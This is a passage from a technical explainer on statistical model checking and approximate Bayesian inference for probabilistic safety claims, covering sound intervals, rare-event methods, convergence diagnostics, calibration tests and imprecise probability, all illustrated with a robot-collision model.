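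This is sound for any true probability p. The upper limit falls below p only if the observed count is so low that, under p, a count that low or lower has probability below δ. The chance of observing such a count, and so of the limit being wrong, is therefore below δ. For a two-sided interval, the same argument applies to each end with δ/2.

Clopper–Pearson needs fewer runs than Okamoto's formula because the formula comes from a simplified, larger estimate of the same probabilities. Testing the robot's claim with Clopper–Pearson takes about 550,000 runs for an even chance of success, barely more than with the normal approximation. About 1.6 million runs raise the chance to 95%.

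*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods for an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence. Okamoto's formula requires 18,445 runs, while Clopper–Pearson requires at most 9,701, the number needed when half the runs fail. If about 2.5% of them fail, roughly a thousand runs are enough, but the engineer doesn't know the failure rate in advance. One solution is to use part of δ for a rough first interval, then compute the number of further runs from the worst case within it.

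### Which tools use sound intervals

Budde and colleagues call a method sound if its intervals contain the true probability at least as often as stated, whatever that probability is. Several common methods achieve this only on average over all probabilities from 0 to 1. The table shows the default methods the researchers found in 11 tools.

| Setting | Default method | Proven sound? | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
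| Number of runs fixed | Clopper–Pearson | Yes | COSMOS, UPPAAL SMC |
| | Okamoto | Yes | C-SMC, PLASMA LAB, older MODES |
| | Normal, Student's t or uncorrected Wilson | No | SBIP, PRISM, FIG |
| Precision fixed | Okamoto | Yes | PLASMA LAB, SBIP |
| | Recompute an interval until it is narrow enough | No | COSMOS, FIG, HYPEG, MULTIVESTA, PRISM, UPPAAL SMC |
| | Chen's method | No, though it appears sound in tests | SMC STORM, older MODES |

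They recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval in both settings. When the precision is fixed, the tool should compute the number of runs in advance from the worst case.

Even specialists have misjudged one of these methods. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) lists the Wilson interval with a continuity correction as sound. All three also co-wrote the paper with Budde, which classes the interval as unsound because it is wrong too often at high confidence levels and for probabilities near 0 or 1, both of which safety claims usually involve. The researchers' own tool, MODES, used this interval by default before changing to Clopper–Pearson.

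### Stopping when the result looks good

Six of the tools in the table recompute an interval as the runs come in and stop once it is narrow enough. This is unsound even with Clopper–Pearson, whose guarantee applies to a number of runs chosen beforehand. An engineer who checks the upper limit after every run is more likely to see one that is too low at some point. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who could continue indefinitely would, with probability 1, get an interval that excludes the true value. The paper reports that this mistake invalidates the correctness proofs in six earlier papers.

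A simple remedy is to plan the checks in advance. With ten checks, each at 99.9% confidence, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most 1%. A confidence sequence removes the need for a plan by giving an interval after every run. The probability that any of these intervals is wrong is at most δ, so the engineer can stop at any time. For models with unknown probabilities, Kueffner and colleagues' tool needed on average one-fiftieth as many samples as the previous best method.

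Another option is the sequential probability ratio test, which decides whether a probability is above or below a threshold without estimating it. If the true probability lies within a chosen "indifference region", the test may give either answer. With a region centred on 0.025, the test could accept the robot's claim when the true probability was 0.0252, so for a safety claim the whole region has to lie below the limit.

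### Averages are harder

An engineer may also want to bound an average, such as the repair cost per shift. Budde and colleagues call such averages expected rewards. A run contributes 0 or 1 to a failure count, but its cost may have no maximum, so a rare run with a very high cost can dominate the average. In one of their examples, the average depends on an outcome with a probability of about one in a thousand. About 61% of samples of 500 runs don't include this outcome, and the normal interval then lies far below the true average. They measured that a nominal 95% interval contained the true value 39% of the time.

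If the value of every run has a known maximum, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sound interval, but the interval's width is proportional to the range of possible values. Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality for a fixed number of runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed share of runs below any given value is within ε of the true share, for all values at once. Moving a share ε of the runs from the bottom of the observed distribution to the maximum gives the highest average consistent with this bound, and moving the same share from the top to the minimum gives the lowest.

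For 10,000 of the robot's shifts, each capped at 34 rounds, ε is about 0.0136 at 95% confidence. If the observed lengths match the true distribution, their mean is 4.90 rounds and the interval is about 4.59 to 5.35. Hoeffding's inequality gives 4.45 to 5.35. The upper limits agree because both must allow for a few unseen shifts of maximum length.

Without a cap, sampling alone gives no upper limit on the mean. Budde and colleagues prove that an upper limit can be derived from the number of states, the smallest transition probability and the largest reward. But for a model with five states and a smallest probability of 0.05, the length of the runs would have to exceed 10^8 times the number of states. In practice, their tool reports a sound lower limit that approaches the true mean as the number of runs grows. A lower limit can support a claim about minimum performance but not one about maximum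 harm.

They also tested the methods on 44 cases from a standard collection, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 runs, the normal interval missed the true value significantly more than 5% of the time in ten cases. Stopping once the interval was narrow enough led to too many misses in 16 cases, and in the worst one only 72% of the intervals contained the true value. Intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality never missed too often, but the method ran out of time in 39 cases when it had to reach a set precision. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues extend the approach to quantiles and to conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of runs, in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025).

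### Conditioning, endless runs and open choices

Clopper–Pearson also works for a posterior if the engineer discards the runs that contradict the data, as in Church's simplest method, but this takes more runs. About 62% of the robot's shifts pass without a report from the sensor, so a claim about these shifts takes 1.6 times as many runs. If the data have a probability of one in a thousand, it takes a thousand times as many. Markov chain methods avoid most of this waste, but their samples are not independent, so these intervals no longer apply.

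A simulation also has to end. Kueffner and colleagues describe someone who tosses a coin until it lands heads. This eventually happens with probability 1 if heads is possible and 0 otherwise, and no finite number of tails can distinguish the two cases. Counting runs that reach a cap as failures again keeps the upper limit sound but reduces the margin. With the 34-round cap, the robot's failure probability is 0.02493, so proving the claim takes about 25 million runs instead of 0.55 million. A cap of 100 rounds barely changes the probability.

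The program must also assign a probability to every choice. For their tests, Budde and colleagues made all unresolved choices uniformly at random, so the resulting intervals do not apply to the worst possible choices.

### Rare failures

As with the car's million miles without intervention, n runs without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure probability. Showing that the probability is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million failure-free runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives a figure of 3 billion runs for one in a billion. The system also has to be considerably safer than the limit to be likely to pass. If its true failure probability is one in two million, it gets through 3 million runs without a failure only about 22% of the time.

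Importance splitting divides the path to a rare failure into stages. Jegourel, Legay and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers*, illustrate it with a neutron passing through a shield:

1. The engineer marks a series of depths in the shield, called levels.
2. The computer simulates many neutrons from the surface and records the share that reach the first level.
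3. It starts new simulations from the states in which neutrons reached that level and records the share that reach the next one.
4. After the last level, it multiplies the shares to estimate the probability of passing through the whole shield.

Suppose there are six levels and one run in ten passes each, so the overall probability is one in a million. With 10,000 runs per level, Jegourel and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval from about 0.87 to 1.17 in a million. Without splitting, the same 60,000 runs would probably contain no failures. But the formula relies on a normal approximation, so the stated confidence is reliable only in the limit of infinitely many runs.

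The levels also depend on a heuristic measure of how close a run is to failure. Most runs die out before the end if there are too few levels, and the overhead becomes large if there are too many. Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, discuss a power system whose quickest route to failure requires the backup supply to fail early twice and the mains to fail late once. A measure that ignores timing would miss this. They improve the method by redrawing the remaining times during a run and by abandoning runs that can no longer fail before the deadline.

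Importance sampling, which Gen's proposals rely on, makes failures common and corrects for this with weights. For example, the engineer could raise the robot's miss rate from 0.05 to 0.5. A collision after d detected obstacles then counts as 0.1 × 1.9^d collisions, and safe shifts count as zero. The expected average is still exactly 0.0245. *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (2012) gives two conditions for a good choice of sampling probabilities. Failures must be frequent, and the failing runs should have nearly the same relative frequencies as in the original program. In the ideal case every run fails and has the same weight, but that weight is the unknown failure probability.

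Ray and Thakkar note that importance sampling can have a guarantee for a finite number of runs if the weights have a known maximum. The weights in the robot example have no known maximum because the number of detected obstacles is unlimited. After ten detections, a single collision counts as 61.

A poor choice of probabilities can also hide failures. Suppose a robot collides through sensor errors with probability one in a million and through brake faults with probability nine in a million. If the engineer makes only the sensor errors more common, 10,000 runs will contain no brake fault about 91% of the time. The estimate will then be near one in a million, a tenth of the true value, and the spread of the weights will not reveal the error. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn that general-purpose methods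 can cause such undetected underestimates when nobody can analyse the system's logic. They train a neural network to mark out a region meant to contain every failure, then estimate the probability of that region as an upper bound on the probability of failure. The region is guaranteed to contain every failure only if, roughly, making a dangerous scenario more extreme never makes it safe.

### Proving part and sampling the rest

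Ray and Thakkar reduce the number of runs by proving part of the program safe. In their example, a solver proves that a safety monitor can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which have a total probability of 0.0057. The tool, DiSE, then samples only those inputs. The overall failure probability is below one in a million if the failure rate among those inputs is below about one in 5,700. Showing this takes about 17,000 failure-free runs instead of 3 million.

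The saving depends on knowing the region's probability exactly and being able to sample from it directly. DiSE assumes a finite set of whole-number inputs, drawn independently of one another. On 126 test programs, it found the exact probability for 59, but its median error margin was 0.0030, compared with 0.0005 for plain sampling. The comparison probably makes plain sampling look better than it is, because its margins came from Wilson intervals, a method that Budde and colleagues class as unsound.

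## What approximate Bayesian inference leaves uncertified

Counting simulated failures becomes impractical when the engineer conditions on a long log, because almost no simulated run reproduces it. Most users of probabilistic languages then estimate the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, importance sampling, sequential Monte Carlo or variational inference. Under suitable conditions, the first three converge to the correct posterior as computation grows without limit, but users do not know how large the error is when they stop.

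### A region the chains never visit

Church's Metropolis–Hastings and Stan's Hamiltonian Monte Carlo are both Markov chain Monte Carlo methods. Each builds a sequence of runs, called a chain. The fraction of the chain in each region matches that region's posterior probability only in the long term.

Suppose the robot stands still while its sensor logs a few thousand rounds, and the sensor reports an obstacle in 11.3% of them. The engineer knows the false-alarm rate but not how common obstacles are, and gives their rate a uniform prior. The sensor is either working, with a miss rate of 0.05, or faulty, with a miss rate of 0.5. A fault has a prior probability of 0.054. Two explanations fit the log:

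| Sensor | Rounds with an obstacle | Posterior probability | Collision probability per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 10% | 0.9 | 0.0245 |
| Faulty | 19.4% | 0.1 | 0.35 |

The average collision probability is 0.057, more than twice the limit of 0.025.

Church's version of Metropolis–Hastings changes one random choice at a time. To get from the first explanation to the second, it has to change both the sensor's state and the obstacle rate. If it changes only the sensor's state, the program predicts reports in 6.8% of rounds. That prediction fits the log so poorly that the algorithm almost always rejects the change.

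Suppose a chain has a one-in-a-million chance per step of reaching the second region. If four chains of 10,000 steps all start with a working sensor, the probability that at least one reaches the fault is 1 − 0.999999^40,000, or about 4%. Otherwise the engineer gets an estimate of 0.0245 and concludes that the robot meets its limit. Longer runs help slowly, since estimating the fault's 10% share with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 180 million steps.

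In this model, the engineer could remove the difficulty by summing over the two cases by hand, as Stan requires for discrete unknowns. But a large model may have a second region that nobody knows about. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo has the same problem with continuous unknowns when a wide stretch of low probability separates two regions, because its simulated particle rarely moves fast enough to cross.

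*An introduction to computational complexity in Markov Chain Monte Carlo methods* (2020) collects results on how the number of steps needed grows with the number of unknowns, d. It grows at least in proportion to d for Metropolis–Hastings, and to the cube root of d for a method that uses the slope of the density. These general rates help in choosing an algorithm, but they omit the constants needed to calculate the error of a particular run.

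### What R-hat measures

Users usually check convergence with a statistic called R-hat, which compares several chains. Let W be the average variance within a chain and V the variance between the chains' means. For long chains,

R-hat ≈ √(1 + V/W)

If the chains agree, V is small and R-hat is close to 1. Users commonly treat a value above 1.01 as a warning. In the example, if each chain's 10,000 steps are worth about 1,000 independent draws, V is about a thousandth of W and R-hat is about 1.0005, well below the warning level. The four chains agree because they have all missed the same region.

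A chain that started with a faulty sensor would expose the problem, since R-hat for the obstacle rate would be about 5. If the engineer draws the four starting points from the prior, at least one chain starts with a faulty sensor about 20% of the time.

R-hat can also fail when there is only one region. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) cites a demonstration that R-hat misses bias in funnel-shaped posteriors, even with very long chains. A funnel has a narrow neck that a chain tuned to the wide part rarely enters. Stan's separate warning for numerically unstable steps caught the problem in that demonstration but has missed problems elsewhere.

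### No efficient test for convergence

A better statistic cannot solve the problem in general. *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* (Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel, 2010) considers every possible diagnostic. The diagnostic receives the chain's rule, a time t, and a correct upper limit on how long the chain takes to converge. It has to distinguish chains that are fairly close to their long-run distribution by time t from chains that are still far from it at some multiple of t, and it may give any answer for chains in between. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event.

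Even so, the task is coNP-hard if the diagnostic has to consider every starting point, so an efficient algorithm for it could also decide whether any given logical formula has no solution. For example, a chain whose state is a string of n bits could jump to a random string at every step unless its current string satisfies the formula, in which case it usually stays there for a long time. If no string satisfies the formula, the chain converges in one step. If exactly one does, the chain converges slowly from that string, but test runs from random strings would almost never find it.

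Specifying the starting point makes the problem easier, but Bhatnagar and colleagues show that it is still at least as hard as a class of problems for which computer scientists expect no efficient algorithm. These results concern worst cases, and many useful chains have proven convergence times, though Bhatnagar and colleagues note that these times are often too long to be practical.

### How many weighted runs

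Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the number of runs importance sampling needs from its proposal is roughly

n ≈ exp(D)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target distribution (usually the posterior) and the proposal, which equals the average log weight over runs from the target. The result applies when the log weight usually stays close to this average. The estimate will probably be bad with substantially fewer than exp(D) runs and good with substantially more.

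Large models need many samples because the number required grows exponentially with the divergence. Suppose a model has 100 independent unknowns and the proposal is the prior. If the data shift each unknown by about 0.63 prior standard deviations without changing its spread, each adds 0.2 to the divergence. The total is 20 nats (units of natural logarithm), and exp(20) is about 485 million.

For a rare event, the target is the distribution of the failing runs. Under the robot's original program, the threshold is 1/0.0245, or 41 runs. Raising the miss rate to 0.5 in the proposal lowers it to about five runs. Estimates only start to become reasonable at these thresholds. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) restates the theorem for rare events and derives an explicit rate, under which one part of the error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of runs. Reducing that part to 2%, the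 robot's margin, would take about 6 million times as many runs as the threshold. The actual error may be much smaller, since Chatterjee and Diaconis didn't try to make their bounds tight. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) aims to close the gap between the necessary and sufficient sample sizes.

One of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples contains an arithmetic error. They give the probability of at least 90 heads in 100 fair coin flips as about 10^−45, and say that a good proposal would need about 10^28 runs. The correct probability is about 1.5 × 10^−17, and their formula for the divergence gives a threshold of about five runs. The error does not affect the theorem, but it makes importance sampling look far worse than it is.

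### Weights that look healthy

An engineer who doesn't know the divergence can be misled by estimating the error from the spread of the observed weights, as Chatterjee and Diaconis prove. For any chosen tolerance, the estimated error will probably fall below it within some fixed number of runs, however difficult the problem is. That number is astronomically large in their proof, so the result is mainly a point of principle. In their practical example, the proposal is 100 flips of a fair coin, and the target is 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Nearly all the early runs have tiny weights because they contain about 50 heads. The spread of the weights is therefore tiny too, although the estimate itself is badly wrong.

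*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes monitoring an effective sample size, computed from how unevenly the weight is distributed among the runs. Chatterjee and Diaconis suspect that any diagnostic based on importance-sampling estimates will have similar problems. They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total, and give a case in which this also fails. The proposal distribution is uniform over a million outcomes, while the target gives one of them half the probability and spreads the rest evenly over the others. A sample of 10,000 runs misses that one outcome 99% of the time. All the observed weights are then equal, which looks ideal, but the outcome's estimated probability is 0 instead of about 1/2.

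Sequential Monte Carlo reduces the problem by introducing the data in stages. It starts with many runs from the prior, weights them by the first part of the log, and resamples, copying runs with large weights and dropping those with small ones. It repeats this for each later part. In the robot example, about 54 of 1,000 initial runs would have a faulty sensor, so the method would probably find both explanations. If the prior probability of a fault were one in a million, probably none of the initial runs would have one.

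Dalrymple and colleagues recommend sequential Monte Carlo for learning world models from data, and note that it converges as the number of samples increases, which matches the asymptotic level of their scale for verifiers. They also cite Mathews and Schmidler (2022), who prove error bounds for a finite number of samples, even when the target distribution has several separate regions. These bounds require limits on how quickly chains converge within each region, which the engineer would have to prove for the particular model.

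### Variational inference can ignore a region

Variational inference can leave out part of the posterior with little penalty, because it usually minimises a divergence averaged over the approximation instead of over the posterior. If the fault has posterior probability 0.1, an approximation that describes the working sensor perfectly but gives the fault no probability has a divergence of log(1/0.9), or about 0.105 nats, and an optimiser could easily stop there.

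Even a known divergence gives only weak assurance. Pinsker's inequality limits the error in any probability to √(D/2), where D is the divergence in nats. A divergence of 0.105 nats therefore allows an error of 0.23. To guarantee an error of at most 0.0005, roughly the robot's margin, the divergence would have to be below about 0.0000005 nats.

The software usually can't determine the divergence either, because its objective equals the logarithm of the normalising constant minus the divergence, and the normalising constant is also unknown. Given a sound upper bound on the normalising constant, for example from an interval method, the objective would yield an upper bound on the divergence. But someone who can compute that bound may be able to bound the failure probability directly.

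### Approximation is hard too

Dagum and Luby (1997) state in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* that approximating a posterior probability "in any sense" is NP-hard. Their result concerns belief networks, also called Bayesian networks, in which each random value depends on some of the others through a table of probabilities. These networks correspond to simple programs without loops.

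The following program shows the source of the difficulty:

```
b = flip(0.5)
if b:
    observe that n fair coins satisfy the formula
else:
    observe that 2n fair coins all land heads
```

If the formula has s solutions, the two branches have weights proportional to s/2^n and 1/2^(2n). With no solutions, the posterior probability of `b` is 0. With one or more, it is at least 2^n / (2^n + 1), which is above 0.999 for ten coins. An estimate guaranteed to be within 0.49 of the true value would therefore show whether the formula has a solution.

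Randomness doesn't remove the obstacle. In *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2013), Huggins explains that an efficient randomised algorithm that succeeds with high probability would contradict a widely held belief about NP. A simple network structure may not help either. *Inference in Hybrid Networks* (2013) proves that guaranteeing an error below 0.5 is NP-hard even for tree-like networks that combine binary and Gaussian variables.

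Dagum and Luby found an exception for networks that contain no extreme probabilities, where their variant of likelihood weighting is provably fast. Huggins explains that, under this condition, changing the values a variable depends on can multiply the probability of any of its outcomes only by a limited factor. The robot's sensor meets the condition because an obstacle raises the probability of a report from 0.02 to 0.95, a factor of 47.5. The collision test does not, because the probability of a collision is 1 if the robot moves into an obstacle and 0 otherwise. World models contain many such rules, so the exception may cover only parts of them.

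### Partial assurances

Bidirectional Monte Carlo measures the error of some samplers on simulated data. *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ancha and Roy, 2016) applies it to annealed importance sampling, which moves a run from the prior to the posterior in stages and gives it a weight. The expected weight equals the normalising constant. Because the weight is never negative, it exceeds 20 times its expected value at most 5% of the time, so a single weight divided by 20 is a lower bound on the constant with 95% confidence.

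Running the stages backwards from an exact posterior draw gives an upper limit. Such a draw is usually unavailable for real data, but simulation provides one. When the engineer draws the unknowns from the prior and simulates a log from them, those unknowns are an exact draw from the posterior for that log. The average gap between the forward and backward estimates, on the log scale, is an upper bound on the Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions between the sampler's distribution and the true posterior.

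For real data, Grosse and colleagues fit the model's general settings to the data, simulate new data from those settings, and check that the sampler behaves similarly on both. They built this procedure into WebPPL and Stan. The bound is rigorous for the simulated data, but its relevance to the real data depends on how similarly the sampler behaves on the two.

In 2020 Huggins and three co-authors published bounds on the errors in a variational posterior's mean and spread. Computing them requires an upper bound on a divergence, which in practice is estimated from sampled weights and can be too low if the sample misses a large one. Stein discrepancies compare a sample with the posterior using only the slope of the log density, so they don't need the normalising constant. But the slope within one region doesn't show how much probability lies in a distant one, so a sample that misses the distant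 region can score almost perfectly.

A developer can also test an algorithm on posteriordb, a public collection of models and data sets with reference posteriors. Many of the reference draws come from long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs that passed strict checks. These draws help reveal faults in a new algorithm, but they are themselves estimates, and the engineer's own model is unlikely to be in the collection.

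### Simulation-based calibration

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a test that needs no reference posterior:

1. Draw values for the unknowns from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set from those values.
3. Run the inference algorithm on the data set to get, say, 99 posterior draws.
4. Count how many of those draws are below the original value.
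5. Repeat this many times and plot a histogram of the counts.

If the inference is exact and the draws are independent, the original value and the 99 draws all come from the same distribution. Every count from 0 to 99 is then equally likely, so the histogram should be flat apart from random variation. Its shape can indicate what went wrong:

| Shape of the histogram | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| High in the middle | Posteriors are too wide on average |
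| High at both ends | Posteriors are too narrow on average |
| Sloping to one side | Posteriors are too high or too low on average |
| Narrow spikes at the two ends | Successive draws are too similar |

An algorithm that ignores the data and returns the prior still passes the check with a flat histogram, because the original value also came from the prior. Modrák (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, fixes this by also ranking quantities that depend on the data, especially the likelihood.

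The test would probably catch the robot's faulty sensor. About 27 of 500 repetitions would simulate a faulty sensor. If the chains never left the working region, the true obstacle rate would be higher than every posterior draw in nearly all of those 27. The last of the histogram's 25 bars would then have a count of about 46 instead of the expected 20.

An algorithm that failed on one data set in a thousand would probably pass a simulation-based calibration check with 500 repetitions. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out and go undetected. Talts and colleagues state that the method offers no guarantee for any single observation, which matters because a safety claim usually relies on one particular log.

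### Calibration for one log

Säilynoja and colleagues adapt the test to a particular data set. They draw the unknowns from the estimated posterior, simulate additional data from them, and rerun inference on the original and simulated data together. The ranks, computed as before, should then be uniformly distributed.

The test model had 50 groups of five measurements and was written in two mathematically equivalent ways. The ordinary test found no problem with either version in 500 repetitions. The new test showed that one version gave biased results when the groups differed greatly and the measurements were precise, and the other did in the opposite case. Stan's warnings also pointed to these problems but didn't show the direction or size of the bias.

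For a model of hare and lynx populations, by contrast, the ordinary test suggested a fault that did not affect the historical data. Its 250 repetitions took 6.5 hours because many simulated data sets were unrealistic and hard to fit. The new test completed 500 repetitions in 2.5 hours.

Inference that misses a region of the posterior can remain consistent as data are added, although Säilynoja and colleagues think biased inference is very unlikely to do so. If the robot's chains never find the fault, the first posterior contains only working sensors, so the additional data come from working sensors too. The second posterior then also leaves out the fault. The ranks are uniform because everything matches a model in which faults are impossible. The ordinary test would have detected this error, so it is still worth running when inference passes the newer one.

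### When an estimate is enough

Hardness results describe worst-case programs. *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (2011), which concerns a network for medical diagnosis, warns against concluding that approximate inference is as hard as exact inference. It gives the example of engineers who use finite element methods to analyse solids and fluids whose equations they cannot solve exactly. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe a similar success with importance sampling, which Donald Knuth used to estimate that about 1.6 × 10^24 paths cross a 10 × 10 grid without crossing themselves. The weights fluctuated enormously, but an exact count later showed that the estimate was remarkably accurate.

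Many decisions also tolerate errors. An engineer choosing between two sensors can use estimates to find the better one, and a mistake may matter little if the sensors are nearly equal. A large margin protects against ordinary sampling error, but less so against a missed region, which raised the collision probability in the robot example from 0.0245 to 0.057 and could have raised it much further.

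For finite discrete programs, an engineer can sometimes get a confidence statement without exact inference. In *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, Chakraborty argues that only one kind of relaxation provably makes the problem easier, given a solver for logical formulas. This relaxation allows a limited relative error and a small probability of exceeding that limit. To compare a probability with a threshold, Chakraborty proposes using a low and a high threshold with a gap between them. For the robot's claim, the high threshold could be at most 0.025, and the low one would have to be above 0.0245 to guarantee that the robot passes.

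Estimates can also help find a proof. An engineer can use sampled runs to guess an invariant or to decide where an interval method should use smaller boxes. If the samples miss a region, the guess may fail the check or the bound may be loose, but a correct checker will not accept a false bound.

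## Unknown probabilities and uncontrolled choices

The robot program's figure of 0.1 for obstacles is hard to defend, because it depends on where the robot works. Suppose the engineer knows only that an obstacle appears in between 5% and 20% of rounds. If q is the obstacle probability, the equation for the whole shift gives

p(q) = 0.05q / (0.2 + 0.04q)

This rises with q, from 0.0124 at q = 0.05 to 0.0481 at q = 0.2. The claim of 0.025 holds only if q is at most about 0.102, so it is no longer proven.

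The engineer could put a prior on q and average over it. A uniform prior gives 0.0304, which contradicts the claim, while a prior split evenly between 0.05 and 0.15 gives 0.0244, which supports it. The engineer has no reason to favour one prior over the other, so using either would overstate what the engineer knows. The average can also mislead at a particular site. Where q is 0.2, about one shift in 21 ends in a collision, whatever the prior.

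One remedy is nondeterminism, which leaves a choice in the model without a probability, so a claim must hold for every way of making the choice. Another is a credal set, a set of distributions that contains every mixture of its members (it is convex) and its own limits (it is closed), so every event has a lowest and a highest probability. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) introduces the idea with Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on either other colour. No single distribution justifies this, because green and blue would each need a probability below 1/3, but together they have 2/3. In the urn's credal set, red has probability 1/3 and green can have any probability from 0 to 2/3.

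Even a program whose probabilities are all exact can denote such a set. *On the Semantics and Complexity of Probabilistic Logic Programs* (Cozman and Mauá, 2017) gives an example with two rules: someone sleeps if they are not working and have no insomnia, and works if they are not sleeping. Insomnia has probability 0.3. Without it, the rules allow either sleep or work but don't determine which, so the probability of sleep can be anything from 0 to 0.7.

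### Modelling people

Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling human behaviour with nondeterminism, because they doubt that any model of people could be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. The world model would specify a set of possible behaviours, some of them perhaps random, and the verifier would check the safety specification for every one.

This avoids false precision, but the set has to exclude something to be useful. If people may stand in the robot's path whenever they like, the worst case is someone there in every round, and the collision probability is 0.05 / 0.24, or about 0.21. If a person steps into the path at most once per shift and there are no other obstacles, the probability is at most 0.05, which is still twice the limit. Any tighter restriction is an assumption about people that someone has to justify.

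*noDice* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2026) extends the exact solver Dice with uncontrolled choices. In its main example, a plane tracks a vehicle crossing a runway. The vehicle starts to the left of the runway, and in each of three steps its driver goes either slowly, advancing one position with probability 0.5, or fast, advancing with probability 0.75. An imprecise sensor places the vehicle to the left of the runway, then on it, then to the right. Given these readings, the highest probability that the vehicle is still on the runway is about 3.6%. This happens when the driver goes slowly, except in the third step, where they go fast if the vehicle has not yet reached the runway. Replacing the driver's decision with a fair coin flip would give about 2.2%, which understates the danger.

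### Who chooses, and when

Computer scientists call a choice demonic if it goes against the claim and angelic if it goes in the claim's favour. For the robot with unknown q, the demonic reading gives 0.0481 and the angelic one 0.0124. A safety claim needs the demonic reading for anything the system's designers don't control. The angelic reading suits choices they do control, such as the robot's policy, because one good policy is enough. Infra-Bayesian agents, such as the one in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), use the demonic reading to make decisions by picking the action with the best worst-case expected value.

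The timing of a choice also matters. Suppose the robot flips a fair coin to pick one of two corridors, a person also picks one, and the two collide if the corridors match. If the person chooses before the coin falls, the collision probability is 1/2 whichever corridor they pick. If they choose after seeing the coin, it can be anything from 0 to 1.

In noDice, a choice can depend on every coin flipped before it in the program, including coins that a real driver could not see. The resulting upper bound is sound but can be too pessimistic. If an engineer instead puts the choice before a coin that the driver sees before choosing, the bound may be too low and give a false guarantee.

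### Interval Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a model in which an agent chooses actions and chance determines the next state. In an interval Markov decision process, each probability of moving to another state is known only to lie within an interval. The robot's shift with unknown q fits this description:

| Result of one round | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
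| Collision | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| Safe finish | 0.198 | 0.1995 |
| Another round | 0.792 | 0.798 |

To find the worst case, we give each result its lowest probability, then distribute the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous result. The lowest probabilities add up to 0.9925. The remaining 0.0075 all goes to "collision", which brings it to its maximum of 0.01. The collision probability x for the whole shift then satisfies x = 0.01 + 0.792x, so x is again 0.0481.

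The usual analysis lets the environment choose new probabilities every time the process reaches a state. For the robot this makes no difference, because the same choice is worst in every round. Changing the probabilities can matter when a quantity does not consistently rise or fall with q. Suppose q is fixed but lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. The probability of exactly one obstacle in two rounds is 2q(1 − q). Both ends of the range give 0.32, but the maximum is 0.5, at q = 0.5, so checking only the ends would miss it. Letting q change between rounds gives 0.68, a sound but loose upper bound.

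### When independent steps cannot change places

Swapping two independent steps of a program should not change its result. With unknown choices it can, as Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) show in *Compositional imprecise probability*. Their example starts with a program that draws an unknown value x, true or false, and then flips a fair coin. On heads, it returns "red" if x is true and "green" otherwise. On tails, it returns "red" if x is true and "blue" otherwise. Green and blue always have equal probabilities in this program. Now rewrite it as follows:

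1. Flip the coin before drawing x, since neither step uses the other's result.
2. Move the draw of x into both branches, since exactly one of them runs.
3. Rename the variable in the tails branch to y, since local names are arbitrary.
4. Add an unused draw to each branch, so that both draw x and y.
5. Move the two draws back in front of the coin.

The new program draws two separate unknowns, and if x is true and y is false, it returns red or blue with equal probability, which the original program could never do. Any semantics that accepts all five steps must therefore treat two programs with different credal sets as the same.

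The standard approach gives up the first step. It uses a monad, a rule for chaining computations that each return something more complicated than a single value, here a convex set of distributions. This monad lets a later unknown take a different value for each earlier result. Moving the draw after the coin flip therefore has the same effect as letting the person see which corridor the robot has picked. A compiler that swapped the draw and the flip could turn a collision probability of exactly 1/2 into a range from 0 to 1.

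If we keep all the rewrites and add the natural rule that swapping the two outcomes of an unknown choice makes no difference, the result is even worse, because an unknown choice becomes the same as a fair coin. An unknown choice between A and B is the same as flipping a fair coin and then making that choice whichever way it lands. By the new rule, we can swap A and B on one side of the coin. Reordering then gives an unknown choice between two fair coins, one between A and B and the other between B and A. These coins are identical, so the original choice is the same as a single fair coin between A and B.

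### Naming the unknowns

Liell-Cock and Staton's repair is to give each unknown a name. In the following version, both branches refer to the same unknown:

```
if flip(0.5):
    x = unknown("a")
    return "red" if x else "green"
else:
    y = unknown("a")
    return "red" if y else "blue"
```

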